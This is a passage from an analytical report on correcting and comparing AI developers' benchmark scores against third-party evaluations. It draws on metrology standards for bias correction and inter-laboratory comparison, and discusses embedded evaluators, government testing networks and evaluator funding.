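| Different benchmark versions | 9 to 37 points on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Lower score on the faulty version | Different version numbers or problem counts |
| Prompt and temperature | Within noise on GPQA Diamond, up to 40 points elsewhere | Either | More unreadable answers on one side |
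| Memory and processing limits | 6 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.5 on SWE-bench | Higher score with more resources | Tasks shut down for using too much memory |
| API errors counted as wrong | Up to the share of failed tasks, often 3 to 7 points | Positive offset | Error codes, timeouts, empty replies |
| Host's token limit too low | Small to very large | Positive offset | Many replies end at the same length |
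| Host ignores reasoning effort | No good estimate | Positive offset if the developer used high effort | Same token use at every effort level |

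## Correcting a published score, and when not to

When a laboratory knows that an instrument reads too high, it subtracts the excess from the readings. An analyst can correct a developer's score the same way, but whether the corrected score is better than the published one depends on how much the analyst knows about the offset in that particular score.

### The rule for known biases

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), better known by its subtitle, *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, sets out the usual rule. A laboratory should correct its result for every significant systematic effect it has recognised, and include the uncertainty of the correction in the uncertainty of the result. For a result y with an estimated bias b, and independent errors in the two,

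corrected result = y − b

u²(corrected result) = u²(y) + u²(b)

Here u(b) is the uncertainty of the bias, not its size, so a bias of 5 points can have a u(b) of only 0.5. JCGM lets laboratories ignore a correction that is insignificant compared with the uncertainty of the result, so an offset of 0.3 points is not worth removing from a score with a standard error of 2.

Some AI scores suit this rule well because the analyst knows the cause of the error and can work out the size of the correction from the run itself. Suppose a model scores 84%, and the logs show that 4% of the tasks failed because of API errors, which the evaluator counted as wrong answers. If the errors struck at random, the score without them would be 84/0.96, or 87.5%. Even if they weren't random, the score without them must lie between 84% and 88%.

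Eurachem's *Treatment of an observed bias*, a 2017 leaflet for analytical laboratories, is more cautious than JCGM. Eurachem's preferred remedy is to change the method to remove the bias. If that is impractical, a laboratory may correct the result, provided it can determine the bias reliably, the correction suits every kind of sample, and the uncertainty falls by a useful amount. Eurachem does not generally recommend correcting a bias of unknown cause, and warns that an unreliable correction can make the result more uncertain.

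Donahue's average offset of +5.0 points meets these criteria poorly, because nobody has separated its causes and the offsets vary too much between pairs for a single correction to suit them all.

### Leaving the bias in and widening the uncertainty

Laboratories sometimes leave a bias uncorrected and state a larger uncertainty instead. NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias* recommends this when a laboratory has documented a bias but does not fully understand its mechanism or cannot reproduce it. JCGM says laboratories should avoid the practice for known significant effects, except in very special circumstances.

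*Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) compared three ways to widen the uncertainty. The table applies them to a score y of 84 with a standard uncertainty u of 2 points and a known bias b of +4.

| Method | 95% range is meant to be | Result | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the score | (y − b) ± 2u | 76 to 84 | 95% |
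| Add the signed bias to the expanded uncertainty | y − (2u + b) to y + (2u − b) | 76 to 84 | 95% |
| Treat the bias as one more standard uncertainty | y ± 2√(u² + b²) | 75 to 93 | 99% |
| Combine the bias with the expanded uncertainty | y ± √((2u)² + b²) | 78 to 90 | 80% |

Phillips and colleagues recommend adding the signed bias, which gives the same range as correcting the score. If the bias exceeds 2u, they extend the range to include the published score, which makes it somewhat wider than necessary. With a bias of +6, the range would be 74 to 84, compared with 74 to 82 after a correction.

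Treating the bias as one more standard uncertainty widens the range around a single score but causes errors in later calculations. Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster (2019), in *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects*, show that √(u² + b²), although common in guidelines, is not a standard uncertainty and must not be used in further calculations. Suppose an analyst averages 25 scores that all share the +4 bias. Each has a widened uncertainty of 4.5 points, so the usual formula for independent errors gives the average an uncertainty of 0.9 points. But the average is still 4 points too high, because averaging does not reduce a shared bias. Anyone who leaves a bias in a score should therefore report it separately, with its sign.

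Not every bias needs this much attention. An article in the OIML Bulletin (2026), a journal of legal metrology, argues against a single mandatory approach because it would make laboratories waste effort on corrections they do not need.

### Subtracting 5 points from one score

Subtracting Donahue's average offset changes a developer's score of 84 to 79. A range of 79 ± 1.5, based on the average's standard error of about 0.8 points, would be far too narrow because it leaves out how far a single offset may lie from the average.

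JCGM deals with a similar case, in which a laboratory applies one mean correction to readings that really need different ones. The stated uncertainty then has to include the spread of the individual corrections around their mean. For a developer's score, the 95% prediction range is

(y − mean offset) ± 1.96 × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the offsets and n is the number of pairs. If Donahue's interval comes from a plain bootstrap, which resamples the 194 pairs as if they were independent, s is about 10.8 points. It already contains the sampling error of both scores, so there is no need to add that again. The range is 79 ± 21, or roughly 58 to 100.

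The corrected score predicts what an outside evaluator, in practice Artificial Analysis, would report. It estimates the model's capability only if the outside evaluator's scores are unbiased.

Subtracting 5 points from the developer's score barely improves it as a prediction of the outside score. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the two falls from 11.9 points to 10.8. If the differences are normally distributed, the correction moves the developer's score further from the outside one about 41% of the time.

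The same problem occurs with real pairs of scores. The correction would lower Anthropic's 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond to 60%, still 5 points above the 55% that Epoch AI measured. MiMo-V2-Flash's score on the same benchmark already matched the third-party score, so the correction would leave it almost 5 points too low. Across Epoch AI's eight pairs, the correction would increase seven of the differences and raise the average size of all eight from 1.4 points to 4.3.

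The correction works much better for an average over many models, because individual departures from the mean offset tend to cancel:

| Developer scores in the average | 95% range around the corrected average |
|---|---|
| 1 | ±21 points |
| 10 | ±6.9 points |
| 50 | ±3.4 points |
| 200 | ±2.1 points |

A researcher who wants to know the average level of 50 models could therefore use Donahue's figure, as long as the models and benchmarks resemble those in the 194 pairs. If many of the 50 share a developer or benchmark, their offsets will cancel out less and the range should be wider. Donahue advises practitioners to supplement developers' scores with independent evaluation, and does not propose subtracting the average from individual scores.

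### Using the benchmark and the developer

An analyst can make the correction more specific by using the average offset for the benchmark or developer in question. Donahue plots both kinds of average. Many of them rest on few pairs, so using them directly would often replace a general correction with a noisy one. A mixed model avoids this by shrinkage, which pulls each group's average towards the overall average, and pulls harder when the group is small:

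estimated offset = μ + w × (group average − μ)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

μ is the overall average offset, τ is the standard deviation of the groups' true average offsets, σ is the standard deviation of the pairs' offsets within a group, and n is the number of pairs in the group.

Suppose differences between benchmarks account for 20% of the variance in Donahue's offsets. Then τ is about 4.8 points and σ is about 9.7. If a benchmark's pairs average +1, the estimated offset is +3.7 with two pairs and +1.9 with 13. A developer's score of 84 on that benchmark would then become 80.3 with two pairs or 82.1 with 13, instead of 79.

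Shrinkage moves the centre of the range more than it narrows the range. If benchmarks and developers each account for 20% of the variance, and the analyst knows both effects exactly, the range narrows only from ±21 points to ±16. To reach ±5, the model would have to explain about 94% of the variance.

Knowing the benchmark and the developer is unlikely to explain much of the variation in offsets between developer and third-party scores, but knowing whether the two setups match might. Epoch AI's eight offsets have a standard deviation of less than 2 points. If all well-matched pairs are similar, an analyst could predict the offset to within about 3 or 4 points. There would also be little to correct, since those eight offsets average less than 1 point.

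### Giving each source its own bias

A statistical model can estimate capabilities and biases together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a good starting point because it already combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits this formula:

log-odds of the expected score = α × (C − D)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula has no term for who reported the score. Adding one gives

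log-odds of the expected score = α × (C − D) + β

where β is the bias of the source. Since the data show only differences between sources, the analyst has to set one source's β to zero or assume that the biases average zero. If only OpenAI scored OpenAI's models, the data could not distinguish a generous evaluator from capable models.

*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar approach for language models that judge other models' answers. It gives each judge a term for position bias and a term for affinity to particular models. The affinity term captures any tendency of a judge to favour its own answers. It would suit developers too, since a company may run its own models with more skill and care than its rivals' models. Estimating it would require one developer's scores for several companies' models, and outside scores for the same models.

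Even without a source term, the ECI is less exposed to developers' bias than it might seem. Epoch AI takes the scores for 14 of its 59 benchmarks from developers, and these are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K. If every developer's scores on such a benchmark were too high by the same β, the model would simply treat the benchmark as easier:

α × (C − D) + β = α × (C − (D − β/α))

Only differences between developers, including differences in which scores they publish, would change the capabilities C. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results and uses its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

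*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, estimates the combined effect of tuning and selective reporting at 0.12 capability units, compared with about 0.55 for a year of progress. The estimate has an average p-value of 0.22, which makes it too uncertain to use as a correction.

### Taking the highest score

When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different reasoning-effort settings or hosting companies, the ECI uses the highest, because Epoch AI wants to capture the upper end of each model's capabilities. This removes low scores caused by faulty hosts or too little reasoning, problems that are common and mostly lower scores. But it also favours lucky runs, which makes the result too high.

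The luck matters most when some models have more scores than others. If all settings were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, luck would raise the best score by an average of 1.2 points more for a model tested at five settings than for one tested at two. Near the middle of the scale, one ECI point is worth about 2 percentage points on the benchmark WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. If this happened on every benchmark, the advantage would be about 0.2 to 0.6 ECI points. That could reverse a near tie, but it is small compared with the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The real effect is probably smaller still, because the setting with the highest score is often actually better than the others.

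Taking the higher of a developer's score and an outside one would do more harm. With offsets distributed as in Donahue's data, the higher score would exceed the outside score by 7.3 points on average, more than the average offset. The ECI mostly avoids this because it lists each benchmark under a single kind of source. An evaluator who wants to use the best setting without inflating its score through lucky runs can choose the setting from one set of runs and report its score from another.

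### Rerunning the test or publishing both scores

Eurachem prefers to remove bias from the method itself, which here means running the model again under matched conditions. This can work much better than correcting the score. In CAIS's tests of three GPT-5.4 models, the average offset was 12.8 points with a neutral scaffold and 2.3 with OpenAI's own scaffold, whereas subtracting Donahue's 5 points from the first offset would have left 7.8.

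After a single outside run, the corrected developer score can add almost no information about the model's average score in the outsider's setup. If the run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of SWE-bench Verified, the corrected developer score, whose standard deviation is 10.8 points, would get a weight of only 2% in an inverse-variance average.

Reruns are not always possible, since the developer may keep its scaffold private or the benchmark may be too expensive to run. In those cases, publishing both scores with their settings avoids reporting a corrected score that nobody measured. ARC Prize does this with its two harnesses. Reuel and colleagues label each score as coming from the developer, a third party or a collaboration, and flag results for which the developer is the only source. These labels leave readers to judge the difference, which may be hard for someone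 who only wants to know which model to use.

A source-bias model is most useful for collections of scores too large to rerun in full. Readers can't learn much from it about one unusual score. Anyone who publishes a corrected score should also publish the original and the correction, as JCGM advises for measurements generally, so that others can redo the calculation when better data are available.

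### When a correction stops working

The offset may change after someone has estimated it. Donahue's data are from March 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. If better scaffolds and hosting raised outside scores by 3 points, the offset would fall from 5 to 2, and still subtracting 5 would make developers' scores 3 points too low.

Subtracting a fixed number of points also fails near the top of the scale. It turns a score of 97% into 92%, which raises the error rate from 3% to 8%. Correcting in log-odds is more sensible there. If Donahue's pairs average about 60%, the mean offset is roughly 0.21 in log-odds and the spread about 0.45. The score of 97% then becomes 96.3%, and the score of 84% becomes 81%, with a range of 64% to 91% instead of 58% to 100%. These figures depend on offsets varying equally in log-odds at every level, which an analyst could check with the individual pairs.

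Correcting a score makes no sense if the developer and the third party measured different things. Subtracting an average offset from GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 would produce a number that describes its performance with neither the provider adapter nor the standard harness. Some methods in chemistry define the quantity they measure. Eurachem says such a method has zero bias by definition, though a laboratory can still carry it out badly. Likewise, the standard harness can't be a biased measure of performance on the standard harness, but an evaluator could misconfigure it.

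Developers might also change what they report if they know it will be corrected. If a popular leaderboard subtracted 5 points from every developer's score, an honest developer with a score of 84 would appear at 79 and have a reason to report 89. A separate correction for each developer would be harder to exploit, but a company could get a small correction by keeping its offsets small on unimportant benchmarks, then inflate its score on an important one. These are predictions from incentives, and the pairs of scores collected so far cannot test them. Rerunning benchmarks on new models would reduce the temptation to inflate scores, because developers could not know in advance which ones an outsider would check.

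### Ranking, buying and safety thresholds

Subtracting the same number from every developer's score does not change their ranking, but that ranking can differ from the ranking by outside scores because offsets vary between models. If two developers' scores are 5 points apart and their offsets vary independently as in Donahue's data, the model with the higher developer score would also get the higher outside score only about 63% of the time. In a table that mixes developer and outside scores, a correction can change the order on weak evidence. A developer's score of 84 would rank above an outside score of 80 before the correction and below it afterwards, even though the corrected score could be wrong by 20 points.

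Rankings need a different correction for luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the winner's curse, the tendency of the top score in a noisy ranking to be too high. The method draws many random samples of the benchmark's tasks, ranks the models on each sample, and measures how far the winner's score on that sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. It then averages the excess and scales it down to allow for the smaller samples. On SWE-bench Verified, the correction lowers the two tied leaders from 79.2% to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranges from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

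This bias has a clear cause and its size is estimated from the data, so it is a better candidate for correction than Donahue's average. But Xu and colleagues' adjustment estimates performance on new tasks of the same kind. It does not predict the offset between a developer's score and an outsider's rerun of the same 500 tasks, because the two scores would share much of the same luck. Xu and colleagues also found a leading group of 13 models, out of 173, that could not be ranked from the data. Publishing that group may help readers more than adjusting the top score by 0.9 points.

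A buyer needs the score for the setup they will use. Subtracting 5 points from OpenAI's 54.4% for GPT-5.4 mini on SWE-Bench Pro gives 49.4%. Judging by CAIS's runs, that is about right for a buyer who will use Codex and 11 points too high for a buyer who will use something like the neutral scaffold. Buyers would do better to use the measured score from whichever setup is more like their own, or to test the model on a sample of their own work.

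Subtracting an average offset from a score can be dangerous when the score is compared with a safety threshold. Suppose a company must add safeguards if its model scores 50% on a test of a hazardous skill, and its own result is 53%. Subtracting Donahue's average of 5 points would lower the score to 48% and let the company avoid the safeguards. But that average comes from ordinary benchmarks, and on hazardous skills developers may report lower scores than outside evaluators do. The outside scores may also be too low because of under-elicitation. Even if Donahue's average and spread did apply, an outside evaluator would have a 43% chance of measuring more than 50%.

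Failing to correct a properly measured bias can also lead to a bad decision. EMUE's *Additive or multiplicative corrections*, a worked example about pressure measurement, compares applying a known correction with widening the uncertainty to cover the bias. It calls the second approach poor but common practice and warns that it can significantly affect pass-or-fail decisions. In the earlier example of a score of 84 with a known bias of +4, the corrected range of 76 to 84 rules out a threshold of 90, but the widened range of 75 to 93 does not.

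JCGM warns against confusing the uncertainty of a measurement with a safety limit. For a threshold decision, the evaluator should first make its best estimate, then add an explicit margin that reflects the harm of a mistake. Suppose the rule requires 95% confidence that an outside score would fall below 50%. A corrected developer score with a standard deviation of 10.8 points would have to be below about 32%. A direct run in the relevant setup, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, would only have to score below about 47.5%.

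## Running regular comparisons between developers and outside evaluators

A new run under known conditions is usually more useful than correcting an old score. AI evaluators mostly do these runs one at a time, often after a dispute has begun. Measurement laboratories compare their results regularly, under rules they agree on before anyone has a result to defend.

### How measurement laboratories do it

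One laboratory, called the pilot, runs each key comparison. Under BIPM rules, the pilot writes a protocol, and a committee approves the comparison before anyone measures. The protocol describes the shared object, the quantity to measure, the timetable and the main sources of uncertainty that each participant must assess. Participants choose how to measure, because the comparison is meant to show what each can do with its own methods.

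The object then travels between laboratories, normally for no more than 18 months. The pilot laboratory keeps remeasuring it to check for drift (Salzenstein, Wu and Pavlyuchenko, 2025, *The Critical Role of International Comparisons in Global Metrology System*). Each participant reports to the pilot within six weeks of finishing, before seeing the other results. The pilot leaves out any value reported without a full account of its uncertainty.

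If a result looks wrong, the pilot asks the laboratory to check for numerical errors without revealing the size or direction of the discrepancy. If the laboratory finds no error, the result stands. *Running of MRA comparisons in length metrology* (Lewis and Eves, 2022) rules out multiple changes to a result, which would give the laboratory repeated chances to guess the right value.

The participants then receive a confidential draft that lists everyone's results by name. From this point a laboratory can't withdraw a bad result unless the cause lies outside its performance, such as a fault in the shared object. It can ask for a separate comparison with one other laboratory, but that counts as a new comparison. If the published result contradicts the laboratory's advertised accuracy, its regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to fix the problem. If the plan hasn't worked six months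 after the problem came to light, the organisation must ask for the advertised claim to be greyed out in BIPM's public database.

There is some evidence from measurement laboratories that regular comparisons help. Salzenstein and colleagues describe a comparison of phase noise, the small timing fluctuations in an oscillator's signal, in which one laboratory's result was far from the rest. The laboratory investigated and found a technical fault. In a 2013 comparison of instruments for counting airborne particles, some laboratories' deviations exceeded their stated uncertainties, but in two later comparisons the stated uncertainties were more realistic and the results agreed better. Agreement doesn't always improve. In the latest comparison of lamps used as light standards, laboratories generally stated smaller uncertainties than in the previous one, but about 80% of the results were within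 1% of the reference value, much as before.

### Proficiency tests and reference materials

Commercial calibration laboratories take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends out test items and scores each laboratory's results. Accreditation bodies expect laboratories to take part regularly. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers, and ISO 13528 covers the statistics, including the z-scores and E_n scores used to judge deviations. Organisers normally keep participants' identities confidential, which makes it easier for laboratories to admit mistakes but leaves customers unable to compare them.

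Laboratories can also check their measurements against a certified reference material, a sample whose value an accredited producer has established with a stated uncertainty. The laboratory estimates its bias by subtracting the certified value from its own measurement.

For AI evaluators, the nearest equivalent would be a set of saved model replies with marks certified by experts. The set should include replies that are cut off, badly formatted or correct in an unusual way. Suppose an evaluator's scoring program rejects 12 of the 300 right answers in the set. The evaluator then knows, without running a model, that the program rejects 4 ± 2% of right answers of this kind. Such a set would be cheap to distribute and would suit a first proficiency test.

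### A protocol for AI models

To test elicitation as well, evaluators have to run models. A comparison could use one open-weight model and one closed model. Every participant would run the open model on its own machines, using the same frozen set of files with a published checksum. The closed model's developer would agree to keep it at a fixed version until the comparison ends. The open model is the better measurement standard because participants can verify that they have identical files and can still run it years later. The closed model is needed because the strongest models are closed. The coordinator can check the closed model for drift by running the same tasks at the start and the end. As with bridging runs on SWE-bench Verified, nine runs each time would usually be enough to detect a change of 2 points.

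The tasks should be new and private. On a public benchmark, outsiders already know the developer's score, and the model may have trained on the questions. A coordinator with no model of its own would give the tasks to every participant, including the developer, on the same day. Three weeks might be long enough to run them. Each participant could publish a checksum of its results file before the coordinator reveals any scores, to show that nobody adjusted a result after seeing the others.

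After each round, the coordinator would publish the tasks so that others can look for errors, then write new tasks for the next round. Every round would include the same frozen open model, so that results can be compared across rounds. If its score in the same setup falls from 62% to 55%, the new tasks are harder. Metrologists link regional comparisons to global ones in a similar way, through laboratories that take part in both.

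Every participant would run both models in a common setup, with the same scaffold, reasoning effort and token budget, and again in a setup of its own choice. Lewis and Eves let a laboratory report results from several instruments, but it has to name one as primary, and only that instrument's result counts towards the reference value. Evaluators should likewise name their main setup before they see any scores, so that they can't try several setups and report the best result.

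Suppose that a developer and three outside evaluators get these results:

| Model and setup | Developer | Average of outside evaluators | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, common setup | 58.0% | 58.3% | −0.3 |
| Open model, free choice | 63.0% | 64.0% | −1.0 |
| Developer's model, common setup | 71.0% | 70.3% | +0.7 |
| Developer's model, free choice | 84.0% | 77.0% | +7.0 |

Differences in scoring or infrastructure are an unlikely cause, because the offsets in the common setup are small. The developer also isn't better at elicitation in general, since it gets slightly lower scores from the open model than the outsiders do. Its 7-point advantage appears only on its own model in its own setup. It may know how to run that model well, or it may have made choices that inflate the score. An outside evaluator can look for shortcuts, such as feedback on whether an answer is right, by running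 the developer's setup and reading the logs.

Companies may hesitate to join a comparison that could embarrass them. In a new field, metrologists often start with a pilot study, whose results do not normally count as evidence of a laboratory's competence. AI evaluators could also start with a pilot study and leave out participants' names. They should publish names in later rounds, because readers need to know whose scores to trust.

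### The reporting form

A score from such a comparison is more useful if everyone reports it in the same way. This is an invented entry from an outside evaluator:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | 77.4%, the average of nine runs on 400 private tasks |
| Standard uncertainty | 0.6 points, covering variation between runs but not the choice of tasks |
| Settings | Model version, reasoning effort, token budget, attempts, scaffold version, tools, API, host, safeguards |
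| Offset from the reference | −2.1 ± 3.0 points from the average of the other participants |
| Known biases | API errors, counted as wrong answers, ended 1.5% of attempts, so the score may be up to 1.5 points too low |
| Conditions | The developer paid for compute and read the report before publication, but removed nothing |

Most of these entries would fit the shared record format that Batzner and colleagues designed for benchmark results. For the last line, evaluators can use AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, to document the conditions they worked under.

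### Where the comparison with metrology breaks down

A closed model belongs to one of the participants, unlike the quantity measured in a key comparison, such as the amount of lead in a piece of solder. The developer can change the model, refuse access, or recognise an evaluator's account and give it better service. Evaluators can reduce the last risk by using ordinary accounts under other names, but they still depend on the developer to keep the version fixed.

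A test task also loses its value once people know it, whereas laboratories can measure the same standard for decades. Sending a private task to a developer's API reveals it to the developer, unless the developer keeps its promise not to store it. The protocol above avoids this problem by giving everyone the tasks and using them only once, but this requires writing a new set for every round.

Developers replace models quickly. BIPM expects a comparison to produce results in two or three years, but ARC Prize tested three successive OpenAI models between July and December 2026. A comparison therefore has to finish within weeks to be useful to buyers. The frozen open model won't be replaced during a comparison, but it will gradually become less like the models people care about, and evaluators who run it well may still run newer models badly.

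There may also be too few independent evaluators for statistical tests of consistency to be reliable. Finally, laboratories must take part in comparisons for other countries to recognise their certificates. AI developers have no such reason to join, though governments and large companies could provide one by asking for comparison results before they buy.

### What governments have organised

The network of government institutes has run joint tests since its founding in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. It covered academic knowledge, answers in several languages and false statements about a supplied text. An open-weight model suits a joint test, but the test measures disagreement between institutes only if each one runs the tasks separately and publishes its own result. Doing this would help explain differences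 such as the one between the two official ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2.

The institutes have also agreed on common practice, which UK AISI expects to make their evaluations easier to compare. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out this practice. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, the US standards institute's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, and names three aims for a protocol: comparability, resemblance to real use, and control of costs. Under the guidance, scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do. This is a good reason to run both a common setup and a free-choice one.

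One of the network's recommendations makes an offset harder to measure. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests reserving 70–80% of a benchmark's questions for tuning prompts and settings, and reporting the score on the remaining 20–30%. This prevents overfitting, but for GPQA Diamond it leaves only about 40 to 59 of the 198 questions. The developer's score covers all 198, so the two scores would no longer cover the same questions. An evaluator who wants them to match could tune on a similar benchmark instead.

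The other is to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large discrepancies. This can catch a badly hosted model, but it makes the outside score less independent of the developer's and goes against the metrologists' rule that nobody learns the size or direction of a discrepancy. The loss of independence is probably small if evaluators check only the two to five trial questions that the guidance suggests, but so few questions make the check weak. If a fault cut a model's success rate from 80% to 60%, the model would still get at least three of five questions right 68% of the time. Having a coordinator do the check would be safer.

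The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves most of the problems specific to testing agents to other documents. Common practice is therefore missing for agent tests, where it would matter most because agents' scores depend most on the scaffold.

NIST has started a separate programme called AITE, which tests models on data that developers can't see. NIST (2026) says it will provide "common data, metrics and scoring". According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, participation is voluntary, and the first tasks concern quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. Researchers can contribute datasets, and developers can submit models. Hiding the data keeps developers from training on the test questions, but it also keeps them from running the same tasks themselves, so AITE produces no offsets. NIST could change this by releasing each dataset to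 developers after recording its own scores but before publishing them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes. Two developers have now given some of them internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic said that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

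OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information before publication and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside the company and has the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under.

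Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report.

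Critics say the programme falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it does not meet Altman's promise.

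These assessments mostly concern alignment and safeguards, so they won't supply many pairs of capability scores. They could still help explain offsets, because an embedded evaluator can read the logs and settings that outsiders usually have to guess. This use is limited because Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about internal-only models, and some offsets, such as the one for o3 on FrontierMath, involve versions that were never released to the public.

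### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

In METR's work at Anthropic, the outside evaluator's figure for how much AI speeds up the company's research was higher than the developer's. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for this speedup in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the reason.

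Anthropic said in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where the central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

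METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range for this speedup as about 1.3 to 3 times.

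The two estimates are largely consistent. A factor of 1.97 is less than two, and METR's range easily includes Anthropic's estimate. METR objects to how Anthropic described an uncertain number close to a threshold, because "not yet" suggests a clear margin that the evidence did not show. The 1.97 comes from a new analysis of Anthropic's data, so an error in the data would affect both estimates.

METR's October estimate does not form a matched pair with the August one either. It covers a later date and compares the models' progress with an earlier period, whereas the August figure compares the speed of research with and without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). News reports blurred the definition further. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's finding was about performance on well-specified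 tasks.

Still, the difference is in the direction we would expect, since a company has an incentive to stay below a threshold that brings new obligations. METR (2026) had also already found in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. On 10 November, five days after METR published its latest findings, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

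Readers can't check most of this themselves because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much they have to take on trust. Benchmark comparisons should need fewer redactions, because a score, its uncertainty and a token budget reveal little about how a company trains its models.

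### Who should pay the evaluators

The best-known conflict of interest in benchmarking concerns FrontierMath. Critics objected that Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding late and that the funding came with access to most of the problems and solutions. The offset between developer and third-party scores would not reveal whether a developer had trained on that material.

Epoch AI withheld about 50 of the original 300 problems to help detect whether a model had been trained on the rest. Such a model should score lower on the withheld problems. But if a model solves a quarter of the problems, the gap must exceed about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant, so a holdout of this size can detect only large effects from training.

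Refusing developers' money is expensive. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000, and few non-profits can spend that on every new model. Other fields accept paid inspection. Customers pay calibration laboratories to check their instruments, and people generally trust the results. But these laboratories have to pass proficiency tests, and they can face legal claims if a certificate is wrong. Salzenstein and colleagues report that many therefore add a safety margin to their stated uncertainties. AI evaluators have no accreditation to lose, so payment would threaten their independence more.

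The main objection to paid auditors is that the developer chooses them. An auditor who reports a large offset may not get the next contract, and the developer can look for a more lenient auditor. Working without a fee does not remove this pressure, because access can matter as much to an evaluator as money. Transluce, for example, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only compute, equipment and workspace. But Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, on terms the two have not yet settled.

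Developers could instead pay into a common fund, run by someone else, that assigns evaluators to models and pays them the same whatever they find. Regular comparisons would also make favouritism easier to detect. Suppose an evaluator scores the frozen open model, in which no sponsor has a stake, 1 point below the other outside evaluators' average, but scores its own sponsor's model 4 points above their average. That 5-point shift might come from special knowledge of the sponsor's model, but the evaluator would have to explain it.
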